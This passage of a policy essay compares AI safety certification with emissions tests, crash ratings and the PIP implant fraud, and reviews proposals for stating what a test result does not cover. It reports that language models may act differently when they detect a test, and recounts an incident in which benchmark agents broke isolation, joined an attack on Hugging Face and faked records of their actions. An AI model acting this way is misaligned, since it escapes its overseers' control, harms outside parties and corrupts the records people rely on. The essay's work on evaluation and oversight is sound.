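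The EU then made new models pass a test on real roads. The limit for diesels stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre, but cars could emit 2.1 times as much in the road test from September 2017 (168 milligrams) and 1.5 times as much by January 2020 (120 milligrams) (ICCT, 2016). The change worked even with this allowance. Using measurements from roadside sensors across Europe between 2013 and 2023, TU Dresden credits the road tests with finally bringing diesel emissions into line with the rules.

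### The passenger's side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began a test in which a car going 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. This "small overlap" crash imitates hitting a tree or another car with one front corner, which is hard on a car because the impact often misses its main front structure. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had altered 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating, "good".

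A good rating in a driver's-side crash test did not always mean that the front passenger was equally protected, though a buyer could easily have assumed it did. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver's-side test had, and a door came open.

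With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material around the driver.

This was not fraud, because the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more cars sooner. Its reason was that people often drive without a front passenger. The engineers also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides.

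The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017 and made it count towards its highest award. In April 2018, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests had earned good passenger-side ratings. By 2023, nearly every car the institute tested earned good ratings on both sides.

### A certificate for breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants under the EU's medical devices directive of 1993. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was its notified body and assessed its quality system and, later, its design file. The file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. It hid this from the inspectors, who announced their visits in advance.

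The CE mark on an implant suggested to surgeons and patients that somebody had checked what was inside. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without examining the implants or the company's business records, which might have shown purchases of industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A British expert group estimated in 2012 that 15–30% of the implants would rupture within ten years, compared with 10–14% for other brands, though it found no sign that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

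PIP was insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient whose implants had been removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court a few months later. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to some of the women who had sued there.

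The ruling is a reasonable reading of the old directive, but it shows how little the certificate guaranteed. A certifier that waits for signs of trouble will seldom see any if the company prepares for every visit. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices therefore requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test product samples during the visit.

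### Evidence that tests save lives

Despite these failures, compulsory or widely used tests can do substantial good. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, so self-certification can work. But the standards specify measurable performance, and the agency buys cars to test and can order recalls.

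Ratings seem to help too. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths with police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the car's type and weight and the driver's age and sex. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The true benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because the records don't distinguish them from other frontal crashes. Drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die than those in cars rated poor, so there was almost no measurable difference between acceptable and good.

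IIHS (2026) estimates that its main crash tests together saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Its researchers compared death rates in good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. The institute was judging its own programme, and its estimate includes lives saved by improvements that manufacturers might have made anyway. Even if half of the improvements would have happened without the tests, the estimate would still be about 24,000 lives.

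The institute also kept looking for what its tests missed. Once nearly all new cars did well in the older frontal test, it studied crashes that had still killed or badly injured drivers of those cars. It found that about a quarter were small overlap crashes, and this finding led to the 2012 test. There is no comparable evidence for New York's hiring audits. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they don't know which employers use the software.

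### A simulated market for AI benchmarks

Volkswagen could prepare for the emissions test because it knew exactly what the test involved. AI developers can do the same with a public benchmark, so keeping the questions private is an obvious remedy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests this remedy in a simulation of developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and consumers. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders over 40 simulated months.

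One simulation study measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model served the consumers whose needs the benchmark came closest to measuring. In the simulation, this gap opens when developers learn that working on what the benchmarks reward raises scores faster than working on what customers need, even if no developer intends to cheat. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, including one on clinical reasoning.

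The wider gaps came from an assumption that skills are weighted slightly differently in a private test. In the private clinical test, medical knowledge counted for less and general reasoning, which the simulated developers had worked on heavily, counted for more. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors. In a version where fixed rules replaced the language models, over 90% of the change in the gaps came from this rescoring, and the models' abilities hardly changed. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy would make real developers behave differently, but it suggests a need to check that a private test measures the same thing as the public one it replaces. Dave and colleagues call their results hypotheses rather than predictions, and they only outline an experiment on whether audits make companies keep their safety promises.

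### How far cars and implants resemble AI

The PIP case is the closest parallel to the certificates that AI companies hold for their management systems. A company could also deceive the notified bodies that will assess some AI systems in the EU, as PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland. But secret checks are easier for those bodies, because an inspector can open an ordinary customer account and test the model that customers get, whereas checking PIP's gel meant cutting an implant open.

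The Volkswagen case is only a partial guide to language models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A language model can behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody planned this. Fines deter a company from cheating, but they won't remove a tendency that its own staff don't know about. Measuring diesels in ordinary use worked, and the same approach could help with language models. The developer of an online model may already have records of how customers use it, but these contain private conversations, so a regulator can't collect them as freely as emissions data from the road.

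Crash tests measure protection against accidents, but the harms that AI safety tests cover can also involve deliberate misuse. A car that protects only the driver is still an improvement, because many crashes are on that side and the other seat is often empty. But someone who wants instructions for malware will look for requests that the tests didn't cover. The comparison with crash tests holds much better for accidental harms, such as wrong advice about benefits.

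Researchers also have time to check whether a car's rating predicts how well it protects people in real crashes. A car model stays on the road for many years with the same structure, and the police record fatal crashes, so the institute could compare its small overlap ratings with eight years of real crashes. By contrast, developers often replace a language model within a year, and nobody keeps comparable records of the injuries each version causes.

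## Ways to keep the limits of a finding attached to its legal status

The crash-test engineers and TÜV Rheinland knew what they hadn't checked, but most car buyers and surgeons saw only a "good" rating or a CE mark. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several ways to tell people who rely on an AI test result what the test didn't check. They disagree most about what to do when nobody can tell whether a clean result means the model is safe.

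### Assumptions on the record

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what a developer has to assume when it argues that a model is safe because it did badly at dangerous tasks. The developer has to assume that the evaluators thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model unable to do the test tasks is also unable to do the real ones, and that the evaluators got the model to show everything it can do, or at least everything an attacker could get it to do.

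Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the law to require developers to publish and defend each of these assumptions, except for details that would help attackers. Outside experts would then review the defence. Wren's maker would have to defend the assumption that persisting after a refusal doesn't help an attacker. It would have to admit that it can't, because the testers never tried persisting, and a buyer might learn more from that admission than from the count of 520.

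Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, which requires more assumptions. They look for "precursor" abilities, such as simple hacking, that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors come first, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop development. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of the assumptions about human misuse, for example if evaluators had versions of the model without safety training and attackers didn't. They see no way at present to justify the assumption that evaluators have found everything a model could do when acting on its own.

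Under their proposal, development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger, or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. They believe that nobody can yet justify many of those assumptions, so the second condition would probably halt most work on advanced models today. A regulator who doesn't want a pause could still adopt a weaker rule from the same paper, that without a justification nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. That rule would be enough to stop a clean result on malware from becoming a certificate for "resistance to harmful use". It would require expert reviewers, who are scarce and would have a lot of discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

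### Acting on a failure, relying on a pass

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart say that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and instructions, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several.

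The 5% was an accurate record of the first test, but it was far below what the model could do. A regulator acting on the 71% has to believe only that the successes were real, whereas one relying on the 5% has to believe that nobody would find better tools. A regulator can therefore reasonably stop a release because of a bad result without accepting a good one as proof of safety, though a developer may feel that neither result helps it.

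Bad results can also be wrong, for example when a grader misreads a harmless answer. A sensible rule would make any stop they trigger temporary while a second team tries to reproduce the finding.

The asymmetry is also weaker when a certificate concerns how often something happens because, as Kaur calculated, for fairly common harms a test that finds no cases can be the stronger evidence.

### A limit set by a public authority

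*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that, before anyone tests a system, a public authority set δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which that limit applies. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate within that range, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The developer has to repeat the test against the same limit if it updates the system or if the system's use changes.

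This keeps the conditions and the error rate on the certificate, and anyone with access to the system can check the result. It also makes the authority publicly accountable for the error rate it accepts. Levy and Perl compare choosing that rate to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for getting around. Under the EU's AI Act, a standards committee or the supplier may end up making that choice.

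Their worked example is a camera system that brakes a car when it sees a pedestrian. They take the limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation, and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched or dirty lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each condition gets a weight, ω, for how often the car meets it, and the weighted failure rates must add up to no more than the limit:

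ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

Suppose the authority chose a much looser limit of one in a thousand, or 0.1%. If glare occurs 10% of the time and the system then fails in 0.2% of cases, glare adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A damaged lens, present 1% of the time with a failure rate of 2%, adds another 0.02. Noise is always present, and its failure rate of 0.05% brings the total to 0.09%, so the system passes. It would still fail one time in 50 with a damaged lens, so the certificate should give the three failure rates as well as the total.

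To measure each rate, the developer takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many small random changes to each, such as added glare. For every altered image, it records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the developer can use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It then averages these estimates over the images and adds a margin of error.

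The example is a proof of concept. Levy and Perl did not certify a real braking system, and they probably couldn't have done so at their chosen limit. They calculate their margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, so getting the margin down to δ takes about ln(1/α)/(2δ²) images, where α is the accepted chance of error. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. A margin of one in a thousand would take 2.3 million images, which a developer could manage. The test also starts only from pedestrians that the system already detects, so a system that missed a tenth of all pedestrians in perfect conditions could still pass. An authority would need to set a separate limit for those misses.

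The method suits narrow systems whose conditions engineers can list, but nobody can list everything that people might type into Wren. It also assumes random disturbances, while an attacker chooses the wording most likely to work. It needs the system's confidence in each possible answer, and a chat model has endlessly many possible answers. When the random changes are typing errors, the bell curve often doesn't fit language models, which removes the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl themselves list the governance of general-purpose models as an unsolved problem. The method might still suit one part of the benefits assistant, such as sorting letters into a dozen fixed categories.

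### Several kinds of evidence in one argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it.

Suppose the benefits office wants to argue that its assistant is unlikely to help anyone commit fraud. The 520 clean answers support this only for English requests to Wren 2.1 without tools. To cover the other two languages, the office would need something else, such as its own tests, and to cover web search it might need a filter that removes instructions hidden in web pages. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that such an argument can combine, including test results, comparisons with other systems, expert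 judgement, records from real use and research into how the model works internally.

A weak safety case puts evidence next to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI safety case template for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. For Wren, the missing argument would have to give a reason to expect that a model that refuses 520 single requests would also refuse a criminal who keeps trying over many requests.

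Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, object more broadly that most safety cases for advanced AI concern the moment of release and argue, in effect, that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers judge a plane safe because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce particular hazards, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also keep the safety case up to date until the plane goes out of service. A named "risk owner" has to accept whatever risk remains or pay to reduce it further.

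Their advice would keep a finding's limits in view for longer than a certificate from one round of tests would. But it works best where engineers know which design decisions prevent which failures. AI developers often don't know this, so their safety cases still need good test results.

The most common failure of safety cases is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a long document written to justify a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Paper safety is a real risk because the developer usually writes the case and wants a favourable conclusion. Kaur suggests adding up how far each piece of evidence could move a reader's odds and rejecting any case that claims more confidence than the total, but isn't sure this would work for arguments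 that mix numbers with judgement.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a legal version, the "Validity Case". Whoever makes a claim about a system must support it, limit reliance on it to what the evidence justifies, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct it. The provider supplies evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations, and the organisation using the system must justify that use in its own setting. Strong evidence can't override separate legal duties, so an accurate benefits assistant would still have to comply with discrimination law. The duty to limit reliance is the most relevant of the three to certificates, because it also applies to the people who read them.

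### How hard the auditor looked

Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much checking they have done. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | The auditor's work | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
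| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of testing, with some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access, test logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
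| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The suitable wording for a finding depends on the level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and got the same results. Wren's laboratory didn't reach even AAL-1, which also involves some red-teaming and interviews with key staff.

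The level indicates how sure the auditor is of the conclusion, which may be that a company's safeguards are terrible. A hurried buyer could take AAL-3 for a better grade of product than AAL-1, so a certificate should never give the level without the conclusion. The two lower levels assume that the company isn't trying to deceive the auditor, so neither would reliably have caught a fraud like PIP's. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading models and, before long, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

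### Three records instead of one score

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend keeping three separate records. The behavioural record covers the tests, how many attempts attackers had, the graders, the uncertainty and how often the model refused harmless requests. The provenance record covers the exact version tested and which figures are estimates. The assurance record covers who did the testing, what access they had and any conflicts of interest.

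They illustrate the need for this with public evidence on ten models, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 for resisting a single attack, 0.37 for resisting a hundred attempts, and 1.00 for how well outsiders could audit it. Llama 4 scored 0.84, 0.52 and 0.33 on the same measures. A simple average would put Claude far ahead, at 0.77 against 0.56. But an office worried about persistent attackers would care most about the score for resisting a hundred attempts, on which Llama did better.

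Those figures can't support a purchasing decision, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against treating them as a ranking. The scores come from different kinds of test, 13 of the 70 basic figures are estimates, and only two of the ten models had a directly reported score for a hundred attempts. A single "safety score" would also have hidden these limitations.

With separate records, an office has more to read, but it can set a minimum for each one so that excellent paperwork can't make up for a bad test result. The records can also expire at different times, since a company's management changes more slowly than its models.

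### Tests without a veto

*Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay by Jeffrey Depp, proposes keeping the tests but dropping the official approval. It was published by the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group in Washington. The essay begins with an accident that July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found faked records of the agents' actions in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A certificate based on those records could have been wrong no matter how large the test was.

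Depp concludes that testing should continue throughout a system's life but that government shouldn't use it to decide which general-purpose models may be sold. Developers would instead write an assurance case (much the same as a safety case) for customers, auditors and insurers to challenge. Buyers could demand audit rights, insurers could refuse to cover careless companies, and courts would deal with actual injuries. Government could still set conditions for the systems it buys.

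Passing a test would not give a company an automatic defence in court. American medical law shows why this matters. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval of a medical device blocked state-law claims against its approved design. For medicines, an injured patient's right to sue over an inadequate warning could depend on which version the pharmacy supplied, because patients could sue the maker of a brand-name drug but not the maker of the generic, which had to copy the brand's label.

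Depp's main argument against official approval is that no finite number of tests can prove that a model will never misbehave. This is a good reason not to rely on passed tests, but it doesn't count against acting on failed ones. If testers find that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, a power to stop the release would be useful even though tests can't prove that other models are safe.

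Two further arguments in the essay do apply to such a power. Compulsory review costs small companies more, relative to their income, than large ones, and officials who get a temporary power tend to keep it. Both are fair reasons to keep the power narrow and let officials use it only after a serious finding that others have reproduced.

Leaving the rest to customers and courts works well when the victim has a contract or can trace the injury to a company able to pay, but badly for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. Most victims of such catastrophes would have no contract with the developer, and the damage could exceed everything it owns. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with these catastrophes, which largely explains why they and Depp draw opposite conclusions from the same limits of testing.

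### A yes or no with conditions attached

An official who has to accept or reject each of 30 bids can still use a record that states the limits of a finding. A driving licence, for example, lists the types of vehicle the holder may drive, an expiry date and conditions such as wearing glasses, and a police officer can still use it to decide in seconds whether someone may drive a lorry.

Brundage and colleagues propose what they call live certification for AI. Each certificate would specify the model version, its safety settings, how customers get access to it, and which changes require a new assessment. If one of those changes happened, the certificate's status would drop automatically.

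Wren's original certificate read, "Wren 2 text chat, tested March 2026, meets the scheme's requirement on resistance to harmful use." Suppose the scheme had set a limit of one harmful answer in a hundred requests for help with fraud or malware. The same test would then support this certificate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pass: fewer than 1 in 100 harmful answers, at 95% confidence |
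| Product | Wren 2.1 only; text chat; no web search or other tools |
| Test | 520 requests for help with fraud or malware, in English, each sent once, March 2026 |
| Effort | Two testers; no attempt to persuade the model after a refusal |
| Result | No harmful answers; upper bound 0.57%, or about 1 in 174 |
| Sensitivity | A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test 59.4% of the time |
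| Unverified assumptions | Independent requests that resemble real ones; accurate grading; the same behaviour outside tests |
| Not covered | Other versions, languages and harms; persistent attackers; the company's management |
| Expiry | 30 September 2026 |
| Retest after | A new version, new tools, changed safeguards, or a harmful answer that the laboratory can reproduce |

The last trigger should lead to a new test rather than straight to withdrawal, because a single harmful answer wouldn't prove that Wren exceeded the limit.

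In November, the official at the benefits office could check this certificate in a couple of minutes and see that it has expired, covers only one of the three languages, and doesn't cover web search. If the supplier has moved to version 2.2, the certificate doesn't cover that version either. The official would refuse approval, and the supplier could see exactly what it would have to test to get it.

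The purchasing form would need to ask for specifics, such as the certificate's number and the version, languages and tools on offer, rather than whether the product holds a safety certificate. The office could then compare the answers with a public register, which might build on the "live AI assurance tracker" that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Sellers will still want a short statement for their brochures, and the scheme could prescribe the wording: "Wren 2.1, English text chat without tools: under 1% harmful answers to single fraud and malware requests. Valid to 30 September 2026."

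Any legal benefit of a certificate should have the same scope as the certificate. If a state gave certified developers a presumption of reasonable care, the presumption should apply only to the version, use and type of harm on the certificate. Wren's maker could then rely on the presumption in a case about malware requested in English, but not in a case brought by Tomás Vega, whom Wren told in Spanish that he could mix bleach with descaler.

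These measures make certificates less convenient, because suppliers would pay for more tests and lose some sales while waiting for the results. Somebody also has to choose the expiry date. Six months is only a guess at how long a result stays useful, though it is more cautious than the four or five years that EU law allows. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an AI system needs a new assessment. If every small update required one, few certificates would last a month, but developers allowed to decide for themselves would seldom call for a new assessment.

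For the gravest harms, the certificate's "Decision" entry may have to be left blank. If an authority would tolerate help with biological weapons in no more than one request in a million, a laboratory would need about three million independent requests, all with harmless answers, to show that a model met the limit. The certificate should then state that no feasible test could determine whether the model meets the limit, as Kaur's reporting template provides. Officials would have to use other evidence to decide whether to allow the model.
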